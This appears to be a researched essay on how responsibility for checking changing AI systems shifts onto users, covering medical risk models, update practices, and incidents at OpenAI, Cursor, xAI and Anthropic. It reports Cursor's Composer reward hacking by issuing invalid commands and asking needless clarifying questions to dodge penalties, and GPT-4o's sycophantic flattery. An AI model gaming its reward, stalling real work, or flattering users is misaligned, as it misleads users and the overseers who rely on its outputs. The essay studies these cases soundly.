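# How the duty to check changing AI systems is shifted onto their users

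## Who is supposed to check a system that keeps changing

Many AI systems keep changing after people start using them. Some learn from new data, and others change when their makers release a new version. Their performance can get worse as well as better, so someone has to check that they still work. The organisations that build and run them often leave this to the person who uses the output, who may not be able to do it.

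In a hypothetical case, a hospital clinician uses software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On Monday the estimate for one patient is 12 per cent, and she decides to wait. Overnight the company that makes the software replaces the model that produces the estimates. On Tuesday she sees a patient whose readings and history match the first patient's in every relevant respect, and the estimate is 19 per cent. In its manual, the company instructs clinicians to verify every estimate before they act on it. She can examine the patient, but she has no access to the old model, no figures on how often either version is right, and no notice that the model has changed.

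The company here is the *developer*, which builds the system and issues its updates. The hospital is the *deployer*, which puts the system into service for others to use. The clinician is the *end user*, who works with the system or acts on its output. One organisation can hold two of these roles: a firm that builds a chatbot and offers it on its own website is both developer and deployer, and its customer is the end user. An organisation's role can also change. If the hospital trained the model further on its own patients' data, it would become a downstream developer, a term the US telecommunications agency NTIA uses in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024).

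NTIA asked the public who should be accountable for AI systems, and it found good reasons to name developers and to name deployers. Developers make the early design decisions and know things about the model that nobody else does. Deployers choose the setting in which the system runs, and some risks appear only there. Both arguments depend on what a party knows and controls. The same considerations can determine how much to ask of an end user.

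### Locked systems, adaptive systems and dataset shift

It matters whether the clinician's software reached the new score by learning or because the company replaced one finished model with another. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, made this distinction in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. A *locked* algorithm does not change with use and gives the same result each time it receives the same input. An *adaptive* algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input may give a different output later. The FDA treated these as the ends of a spectrum. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, describe the difference in terms of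 parameters, the numbers inside a model that determine its output. A locked system's parameters are fixed before release, while an adaptive system keeps adjusting them.

A developer can still replace a locked model by hand, so the clinician's two scores could have come from two locked models in succession. That is the more likely explanation in medicine. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, an overview of US radiology regulation, reported that most of the AI algorithms the FDA had authorised at the time were locked.

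A locked system can also get worse even though nobody changes it. *Dataset shift* is a mismatch between the data on which developers built a model and the data it now receives, and it lowers the model's performance. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) sorts its causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. For example, a routine update to a hospital's record software may alter the definition of a variable that the model uses. A city hospital may take over rural practices and acquire patients unlike those in the training data. People with few or no symptoms may come in for tests after a celebrity's diagnosis.

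The University of Michigan's hospital used a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a vendor of health-record software. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the university's first COVID-19 hospitalisation, the hospital paused the model's alerts because nurses had reported that there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital's committee for clinical AI, attribute the problem to dataset shift, saying that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

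Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the alerts in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* and were more careful about the cause. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent. But hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, which could account for the higher share. The team did not measure the model's accuracy, so the count shows that the burden on staff grew but not whether the model had become less accurate. Neither team identifies an update as the cause.

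### Three ways of updating

The usual remedy for dataset shift is to retrain the model on newer data. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) sets out three frameworks for doing so.

| Framework | Update frequency | Performance monitoring | Data collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Infrequent | Ad hoc | Ad hoc |
| Dynamic | Regular | Continuous | Ad hoc |
| Continuous | Regular | Continuous | Ongoing |

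Under conventional updating, an auditor on an occasional visit, or perhaps a user, finds a particular fault, and the developer then gathers data and issues a new version to repair it. The wait can be long. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of heart surgery. Patient outcomes improved quickly and the model soon went out of date, but its successor came some 13 years after the original. QRISK, a score for cardiovascular disease, gets a new version every year but can still drift between versions.

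In dynamic updating, the organisation also monitors performance in real time for drift, anomalies and bias, but it still issues each update separately. Hatherley allows that these updates may come at set intervals or only when there is an opportunity, so this framework differs from the conventional one more in its monitoring than in how often updates are made.

In continuous updating, data collection becomes part of normal work, and both the data and the monitoring results feed back into the model. (Jenkins and colleagues call this last arrangement "dynamic", which can make the word ambiguous.) A model updated this way should react faster to a changing population, but it is harder to test. Because it changes with every new data point, each version can be validated only on the next one. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that one must validate the system that produces the versions. They also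 point out that a patient's score could change from one day to the next even if their risk factors have not.

Conventional updating relies on end users to find faults. Continuous updating relieves them of much of that work, but they no longer have a stable system whose behavior they can learn.

### Change over time and divergence between sites

The clinician's two scores are an example of what Hatherley and Sparrow call diachronic evolution, in which one system responds differently to the same input at different times. They think writers on adaptive systems have neglected synchronic variation, in which copies of a system respond differently to the same input at the same time. Suppose the clinician also works at a second hospital that runs the same product, and each hospital's copy has learned from that hospital's patients. She enters identical readings at both on the same day and gets two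 different risk scores.

Copies diverge in this way only if they learn separately, from different data or from the same data in a different order. Developers can sometimes prevent this through federated learning, in which many sites train one shared model while each keeps its own data on site. Many hospitals may be unable to afford the infrastructure this requires, and it can reduce accuracy at a particular site. Divergence can also be useful, because a copy that has adapted to a minority population may serve those patients better than a general model would.

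When the scores differ, the newer one is not necessarily right. Hatherley stresses that an update can make some outputs worse, and users often cannot tell why the new version disagrees with the old, which he calls update opacity. The clinician may not notice a disagreement, since real patients are rarely similar enough to reveal it. A developer that keeps both versions can run them on the same records and count the differences, but someone at a single hospital cannot see how its copy compares with the others.

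Hatherley and Sparrow grant that clinicians have always dealt with new tools and with hospitals that do things differently, but they worry that adaptive systems may change faster than clinicians can adjust. They offer no measured rate of change, so this is an argument about what could happen.

### When a duty to check is fair

"Responsibility" can mean a duty, such as a lawyer's duty to a client, or it can mean that others may properly hold a person accountable for an action. The two senses are easily confused, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes them. An instruction in a manual gives the user a duty, and after an accident it tends to bring blame too. The user may then become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for an automated system she hardly controlled.

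Philosophers usually hold that blame requires both control and knowledge, and that the two together are sufficient. On one standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has control if she could have done otherwise. The knowledge condition is harder to define. The encyclopedia's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses the case of John, who presses a wall button in a fitness centre and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, his ignorance seems to excuse him. But if he threw away the operating booklet unread when he started the job, his ignorance may be his own fault, and most philosophers think that culpable ignorance does not fully excuse someone. Some hold that John is to blame only if he knew he was doing wrong when he threw the booklet away.

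A clinician who ignores the manual differs from John in one respect, though a developer might equate the two. John's booklet contained the fact he needed, but a clinician who carefully reads an instruction to verify every score learns nothing about the new model.

These are conditions for blame, but Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) apply them to duties in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They start from the idea that human oversight exists to reduce risk. A person can do this reliably only if some action open to her would avert the risk, she knows of the risk and the action, she can carry the action through, and she wants to. They argue that the first three conditions are also enough for moral responsibility. It follows that a person who lacks one of these three can't reliably reduce risk and is a poor target for blame.

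It is fair to expect a user to check a changing system if four conditions are met: she can observe the failure, she has the time and tools to check, she has the authority to stop or correct the system, and someone has told her that it changed. An organisation that imposes this duty when a condition that matters is not met is shifting responsibility onto her.

The Michigan nurses could see their problem because too many alerts are hard to miss, but a loss of accuracy is much less visible. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates how a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 would perform on patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, the older model would miss one more of the 11 with sepsis and raise seven more false alarms among the 89 without it. To notice that, a clinician would need to know every patient's outcome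 and the earlier error rate.

Users differ greatly in the time and tools they have for checking. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) observes that individuals usually lack the audit functions that institutions maintain. *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that checking is also harder where connections are unreliable, mobile data is expensive and authoritative sources are behind paywalls. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) suggests that showing users several kinds of supporting information may reduce misplaced reliance on AI answers. That information helps a user judge a single answer, but it doesn't show whether the system's error rate has changed.

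The amount of authority needed depends on the job. For software that assesses university applications, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough for staff to be able to disregard its output and report problems to the provider. A "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does not work, is not enough. The clinician can overrule a score for one patient, but she cannot switch the model off or bring back Monday's version.

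*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. In each situation the screen showed six actions, and a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them open, depending on the participant's group. The last situation ended in a crash whatever the participants chose. People with a single open action felt less responsible than people with two or more, and there was no significant difference between having two, four or six. Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because rejection could not save the drone. The study measured how responsible people felt, in a simulation with no real consequences, so it cannot settle who is responsible. It does suggest that ordinary judgement follows the control condition on responsibility.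 The single-action group also made the most accurate decisions, so taking authority away from a person can improve safety. In that case it seems wrong to keep treating her as the accountable checker.

For a developer that issues separate versions, notice is the easiest test to meet, because the developer knows the date of each release. With continuous updating there may be no date to announce, and Hatherley doubts that anyone could keep documentation current for a system that changes every other day. Even with notice, a clinician who learns that the model changed on Monday night has a reason to be more careful on Tuesday but cannot tell whether the change was for the better.

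### What users can fairly owe

Some duties do belong to users, because they know their own situation and decide what to do with the output. Finlayson and colleagues regard clinicians as generally responsible for identifying and reporting emerging problems. In their checklist, a hospital committee monitors the model's accuracy, while clinicians report things the committee could easily miss, such as a new template for patient notes, patients unlike those the service normally sees, or risks that have begun to look too high.

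Users outside medicine also set their own limits. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) describes small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria where people checked AI drafts most carefully when the work was going to an outside audience. A partner in a legal practice would not rely on AI for current law without a way to verify how the tool kept up to date. Developers and vendors could not have made these decisions, because only the workers knew where a draft was going and what harm a mistake would do. It helped that the partner was free to refuse, which a clinician may not be able to do if the hospital has built the score into its routine.

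It is fair to ask the clinician to enter the readings correctly, weigh the score against the patient in front of her, overrule it when the two conflict, and report scores that look wrong. She can do each of these with what she has. But finding out whether Tuesday's model is less accurate than Monday's requires both versions of the model, which the company has, and the outcomes of many patients, which the hospital has. Sterz and colleagues exclude monitoring system performance from their definition of human oversight.

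## How systems change after people have begun to rely on them

A developer can change what the clinician sees without replacing the sepsis model. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) lists other changes that can alter an output or its meaning for the person reading it: recalibrating the model, revising how the software processes its inputs, moving a threshold, or updating other software the system depends on. If the developer lowered the score at which an alert appears, the clinician would get more alerts even though every estimate stayed the same.

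The best-documented cases come from chatbots and coding assistants, because several companies have published accounts of changes that went wrong. Only the companies have full records of what they changed and when, so these accounts are hard to replace. But the companies are describing their own mistakes, and faults that nobody noticed go unreported.

### Retraining: GPT-4o in April 2025

A developer retrains a model to correct faults, add newer data or make it more pleasant to use, then replaces the old version with the new one. The user sees the same product under the same name, even though the model's parameters have changed.

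OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within a year of its launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how these updates are made. The company first trains a base model on examples of ideal answers. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

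OpenAI's update to ChatGPT of 25 April 2025 combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

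The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because the trial users liked it. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied on signals such as thumbs-up clicks, which the training had just rewarded the model for earning.

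OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported the withdrawal as a response to users' complaints. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admits that it said too little in its release notes.

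### Retraining every few hours on users' reactions

OpenAI used thumbs-up clicks as one reward signal among several. Cursor, which makes a code editor, bases much more of its training on what users do. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and she can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

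Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. It can set a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or simply *p* − 0.25. This is positive only when *p* is above 25 per cent, so training pushes the model to show nothing below that level. (Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and takes account of a suggestion's size, for instance.)

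Cursor adjusts the parameters by working out which small change would have made each suggestion more likely, weighting that change by the reward, and averaging over many suggestions. The calculation is valid only for suggestions from the current version, so after each adjustment the company has to release the new version and collect new reactions. In September 2025 one round took one and a half to two hours, and Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher.

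By March 2026 Cursor was applying a similar method to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands for programmers. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. It first tests each version, then releases it if there is no significant decline. In A/B testing of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

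Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through behaviour its designers did not want. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded attempts never earned a negative reward. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise code it hadn't written. Cursor found the second problem through its own monitoring and changed the reward, as it had for the first.

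Jackson and colleagues think reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to sustain. They argue that reward hacking on a benchmark just produces a higher score, while people trying to get work done are less forgiving. Users' reactions can limit it only if the reward captures what they want, and in both of their examples it did not. A programmer could be annoyed by a needless question but could not know that a flaw in the reward had caused it. Neither Jain nor Jackson and colleagues mention telling users about each new version, and several notices a day would be hard for anyone to use.

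### Continual learning, forgetting and feedback loops

Cursor tests each version of Composer before releasing it. But an adaptive system changes through continual learning, so there may be no separate release to test. The user sees only the outputs. Hatherley and Sparrow describe several ways this can go wrong in medicine.

A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia classed patients with asthma as low-risk because of a true but misleading correlation in its original training data. An adaptive system could learn a similarly misleading association after doctors have begun to rely on it.

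A system may also overwrite earlier learning as it learns from new data. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*, and it can make performance drop suddenly. If the sepsis software learned all winter from wards full of influenza patients, for example, it might become worse at assessing people who had just had surgery, and a clinician who had come to trust it with those patients would have no warning.

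An attacker could exploit the same openness to new data through *data poisoning*, feeding a system misleading examples so that it learns the wrong thing. Hatherley and Sparrow point out that an attack on a locked system can affect only individual outputs, while an attack on an adaptive system could interfere with all its later use.

A *feedback loop* arises when a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from, which can happen even if the system is retrained only occasionally. Suppose the sepsis software gives a patient a high score, the clinician starts antibiotics early, and the patient never develops sepsis. The record now pairs worrying readings with a good outcome. If the company retrains on thousands of such records without accounting for the treatment, the new model may give similar patients lower scores, and clinicians may then treat them too late. The clinicians in this example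 used the software properly, and being more careful with each patient would not have helped, because their good decisions were what made the data misleading.

Training Composer produced a similar loop. The model could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking a clarifying question, so training made questions more common and edits rarer. Jackson and colleagues report that the rate of editing falls steeply if nobody intervenes.

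Users may also try to steer a system that learns from them. Hatherley and Sparrow imagine clinicians choosing which data to enter to influence a medical system, as people already do with recommendations on Spotify or Netflix. They present all of these as risks and do not report how often any of them happens.

### New instructions for the same model: Grok in 2025

A hosted model runs on computers that its provider controls, and people reach it through a website, an app or another program. The developer can change the model's behaviour by editing its *system prompt*, the written instructions it receives along with a user's message. This requires no training and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. An edit can reach every user at once, and most users never see the instructions.

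Elon Musk's company xAI had three public failures of this sort in 2025 with Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. In February, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

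On 14 May, at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt again. Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who asked about a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours and someone deleted many of them, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

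In its eventual statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had bypassed the normal review, so the incident reveals little about what xAI's tests would miss. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from editing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It did not name the person responsible or explain how the change had got through.

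These measures did not prevent the third failure. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reported that xAI apologised and blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot. The company said that the underlying language model was not at fault and that obsolete code, active for 16 hours, had made Grok susceptible to users' existing posts on X, including extremist ones.

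xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions a few days earlier. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found that over the 4 July weekend the company had told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. It's hard to tell from xAI's explanation how much this edit contributed and how much the obsolete code did. Anyone who read the published prompt could have spotted the new line, but could not have predicted how it would interact with code that xAI had not described.

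### Faults in the software around the model: Claude in 2025 and 2026

The *serving software* divides users' requests among computers and turns the model's calculations into text. Providers change it to make a model faster or cheaper to run. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that some providers may also quietly substitute compressed models to save money or lighter ones at busy times. Their monitoring of hosted models flagged dozens of suspected changes.

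Many users of Anthropic's Claude suspected something of the kind in August 2025, when its answers seemed to get worse. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load, and its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs that overlapped in time.

On 5 August Anthropic's software began mistakenly sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how the software spread requests among servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The routing was "sticky", so once a person's request had gone to the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too.

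The other two bugs appeared in late August. One was a misconfiguration that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other followed an attempted repair. A language model chooses each piece of text from a list of candidates with different probabilities, and in December 2024 Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable one. It added a workaround. In August 2025 engineers thought they had fixed the underlying cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug. This bug appeared only under certain conditions, and the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

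Users noticed the decline before Anthropic did. Their reports began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell them apart from ordinary complaints and did not open an investigation until late August. Its own evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The company deployed a fix for the routing bug on 4 September and finished installing it on its own platform by 16 September.

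Anthropic told users about the bugs in stages. On 9 September it admitted on its status page that bugs had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests for almost a month (quoted in Willison, 2025). Three days later it reported in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had identified the causes, and it published the full account on 17 September.

"A small percentage" was accurate but could easily mislead. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. People who send many requests have many chances to meet a rare fault. If each request had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of going astray, a person who sent 45 of them would have about a 30 per cent chance of being affected at least once. (The real chances were not independent, because of the sticky routing.)

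Claude Code users had a similar experience the following spring. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that people described very different symptoms depending on when they used the tool and which features they used. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identified three causes, none of which involved changing the model's parameters.

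| Change in Claude Code, 2026 | Purpose | Effect | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | Shorter waits | Weaker answers on some tasks | 4 March – 7 April |
| Older reasoning deleted when a user resumed an idle session | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive | 26 March – 10 April |
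| Length limits added to the system prompt | Less wordy answers | Worse coding | 16 – 20 April |

Anthropic explained the first change in a message inside the product. When users complained, it added more notices and an easier way to choose a setting, but most people kept the medium default, and the company eventually reversed its decision. The second change passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, partly because two unrelated experiments made its bug hard to reproduce. It probably also used up customers' allowances faster than they expected. Anthropic tested the third change for weeks without finding a decline. It found a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set after the complaints.

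The first two changes were both in force between 26 March and 7 April. A programmer who got poor results then might have been affected by either or both. If she knew the default had changed, she might have blamed that when the other change was responsible. She could have raised the effort setting and still had a tool that kept losing its earlier reasoning.

### Personal memory

Some systems also change separately for each person, in response to that person's own use. A chatbot with a memory feature keeps details from a user's earlier conversations and supplies them to the model in later ones. The model's parameters stay the same, but it receives different text for each user, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers. A user may welcome this, though she may not know which remembered detail affected a given answer.

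There's little evidence on how memory affects the quality of answers. In its account of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but says it has no evidence of a broad effect. If memory can worsen sycophancy, a developer's tests on new accounts could miss a problem that appears only after weeks of conversation with one person.

In medicine, adapting a system to one person can change the model's parameters themselves. Hatherley and Sparrow mention wearable and implanted devices that researchers have designed to detect abnormal heart rhythms or predict seizures in a particular patient. If each device kept learning from its own patient, the copies would diverge, as copies at different hospitals can, and a regulator might have to monitor each one to know whether the devices were safe.

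Memory also makes complaints harder to interpret. When a user reports that her chatbot has got worse, the developer must work out whether the cause is a change to the product for everyone or something in her own history. She can't easily find out by comparing her chatbot with a friend's, because the friend's has a different history.

### Users as the alarm and as the training signal

In the GPT-4o, Grok and Claude cases, people outside the companies noticed the fault or helped to reveal it, though OpenAI's expert testers had sensed a problem before the launch. Grok's replies about South Africa were bizarre and public, and they stopped within hours. OpenAI took a few days to withdraw the GPT-4o update, which had gone to all its users. The Claude faults affected only some requests, so reports conflicted, and the company took weeks to find the causes. User complaints seem to work best for obvious,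 widespread faults, which a developer's own checks are also most likely to find.

Anthropic says that people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples allowed it to identify the 2026 faults. After the 2025 bugs, it had asked users to keep reporting problems, which is reasonable because engineers who can't freely read private conversations need users to show them what went wrong. But a report is only a starting point. Users who saw Thai characters in August 2025 could observe the failure, but only Anthropic had the server logs, the earlier versions and the power to restore them, and its customers kept working with a faulty product until it used them.

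A complaint is deliberate, but the reactions that companies use for training often are not. Someone who presses Tab to finish a line of code may not find the mistake in it until a day later. Someone who clicks thumbs-up may be responding to flattery. Cursor's measure of whether an edit remains in the code is better in this respect, because it gives users some time to reconsider. But code can also remain because nobody has examined it. A company that treats acceptance as evidence of quality is relying on a check that the user may never have made.

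### The case for frequent updates

Developers have good reasons to keep changing their systems. OpenAI was able to reduce the harm from its April update quickly, on a Sunday night, before it began the full withdrawal. Chauvin and colleagues mention the need to respond to new *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Ferrario and Hatherley reject a general halt to updates because it would leave dataset shift uncorrected.

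Cursor also argues that learning from live use avoids the errors that come from simulating users. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, and Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. They also hope to adapt Composer to organisations whose code differs from the norm. The gains that Cursor reports are modest, and they are based on what users accepted or kept, not on whether the code was correct.

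These reasons support being able to update quickly, but not releasing every change quickly. Undoing a harmful update is urgent, whereas making a chatbot's tone more agreeable can wait for another week of tests. Both OpenAI and Anthropic moved toward more cautious releases after their failures. Anthropic promised longer trial periods and gradual release for any change that might make Claude Code less capable, and said that more of its staff would use the same version as the public. OpenAI said that it would block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good, and that it would announce even subtle changes. For some updates, it also planned an early testing phase that users could choose to join. Those volunteers would know they were testing an unfinished model, unlike the people who used ChatGPT that April weekend.

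## Terms of use, warnings and approval prompts that make the user the checker

The promises OpenAI and Anthropic made after their failures were public statements of intent. They are separate from the contract a person accepts when she opens an account, which usually makes her responsible for checking what the system produces.

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines such contracts from the standpoint of a consumer in the EU. The team read 21 documents, as they stood on 6 November 2025, covering six generative AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek, Google's Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat. They drew up a codebook of 59 questions, such as whether the provider gives any assurance of quality and who is liable for outputs. For each service, two people from a group of four answered the questions separately. In 57 cases only one of the two recorded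 the information, and in 29 cases they recorded different things. One of the four, who had worked with legal terms before, reviewed the text with each pair and settled every disagreement.

Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, did a similar study of tools that write and edit code. It covers 14 documents for nine tools, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Replit and Claude, all accessed by 12 February 2026. Two researchers read the documents independently and sorted the clauses under four headings: ownership, responsibility and liability, use of data, and delegated use. Treude quotes clauses but mostly doesn't count them, so the study is better evidence of how providers word their terms than of how common each clause is.

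Both studies examined what providers wrote, but neither tested whether users could follow the terms. Pandit and colleagues cite earlier research that found consumers do not read them.

### The handover, clause by clause

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice her landlord must give before raising the rent. She uses the answer in a letter to him, but the answer is wrong.

The provider usually supplies the service "as is", which means the tenant accepts it with any faults it has. Pandit and colleagues found this wording in every set of terms except Google's, and all six providers disclaimed warranties. A warranty is a promise about quality, so without one the tenant would struggle to argue that a wrong answer breaks the contract. None of the six providers gave any assurance of accuracy, performance or stability, and none clearly described the features a customer would get. If the chatbot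 became worse at tenancy law, the tenant would have no agreed standard to hold it to.

The terms also give users a duty to verify. Under OpenAI's terms, as Treude quotes them, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness", with human review where appropriate. In its Copilot terms, Microsoft (2025) told users always to check information before deciding or acting. The tenant can do this reasonably well, because a government website probably states the rule, but checking is much more work for a programmer whose assistant has just changed twenty files.

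All six providers in the EU study also made the user solely responsible for keeping outputs within their rules and liable if a third party complained, and none accepted liability of its own. GitHub requires programmers who use GitHub Copilot, a coding tool separate from the Copilot assistant, to ensure that its suggestions do not infringe anyone's intellectual property or privacy. A programmer can search public code for a match, but she cannot see what code the developer used to train the model. Pandit and colleagues note that an output depends on the model and the provider's hidden instructions as well as the user's request. A user who gets a forbidden output can only reword the request, without knowing whether that will help. The provider may suspend or close her account, and the team found no clear explanation of which violations lead to which penalty.

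An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Under the October 2025 Copilot terms, users agreed to cover claims against Microsoft that arose from their use of Copilot, including Microsoft's legal fees. If the tenant published a false statement that Copilot had written about her landlord, and he sued Microsoft, Microsoft could ask her to pay for its defence. Treude also found indemnities at Replit, Cursor and JetBrains, though their scope differs. OpenAI promises to cover some losses for its business customers, but not if they disabled, ignored or did not use relevant citation, filtering or safety features. That condition is easier to justify than the consumer clauses because it concerns safeguards that the customer was able to use.

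A cap then limits what the user can recover. Anthropic caps its total liability at the greater of $100 and an amount based on what the customer has paid. Under this clause, a tenant who had paid $60 and lost $2,000 could claim no more than $100, even if the company was at fault. Courts and statutes may override such clauses, but she can't easily tell from the contract when they do. Most of the six providers refer only vaguely to applicable law, and Anthropic tells consumers that they "may have legal rights".

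The last clause lets the provider change the service. All six promise 30 days' notice of a change to the terms but reserve the right to change the service without notice. Microsoft also reserved the right to limit Copilot's speed or performance as it thought necessary, and to drop any feature at any time for any reason.

### A duty to verify something that may change at any time

These clauses give the tenant a month to consider a new arbitration procedure but no warning before a different model starts answering her questions, and she still has the same duty to verify the answers.

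If she checks every answer against an official source, it doesn't matter which model wrote it, but she does most of the research herself and the chatbot saves her little time. She could check everything at first, learn which kinds of question the chatbot handles well, and then concentrate on the rest, but this only works while the chatbot stays roughly the same. The provider can replace it overnight, and what she learned last month may then be wrong without her knowing. A programmer who uses Cursor's Composer, which can change several times a day, has even less time to learn.

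At least where the wording is as strict as Microsoft's, a provider could correctly reply that the contract never allowed the shortcut. But then the only safe way to use the product removes much of the reason for using it, and providers do not advertise their products that way.

She could instead try to detect changes, for example by asking the chatbot the same fifty questions with known answers every week. This would be tedious without a small program to do it, but Microsoft forbade Copilot users to access the service with bots or other programs. All the providers except Google also prohibited jailbreaking and reverse engineering. These bans have other purposes, such as preventing abuse, but they also rule out some of the more practical ways of checking.

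Pandit and colleagues conclude that consumers have responsibilities they cannot fulfil without violating the terms. This is too strong for single answers, because the tenant can look up the notice period without breaking any rule. The conclusion is closer to the truth for copyright in generated code, or for noticing that a service has become less accurate.

Terms of use can also restrict whom users tell about a problem. Mistral prohibited customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it. The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers to report such incidents, but Mistral's terms did not distinguish these organisations from individual consumers. A consumer who found a dangerous fault might therefore think she could tell only the company.

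Keeping up with changes to contract terms can take a lot of work. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), from the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, described June's changes to Microsoft's business terms as the third monthly rewrite in a row to affect AI services, and reported that several changes went unannounced. A large company can pay a consultant to follow these changes, but a consumer has to do it herself.

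### Whether the terms are unfair under EU law

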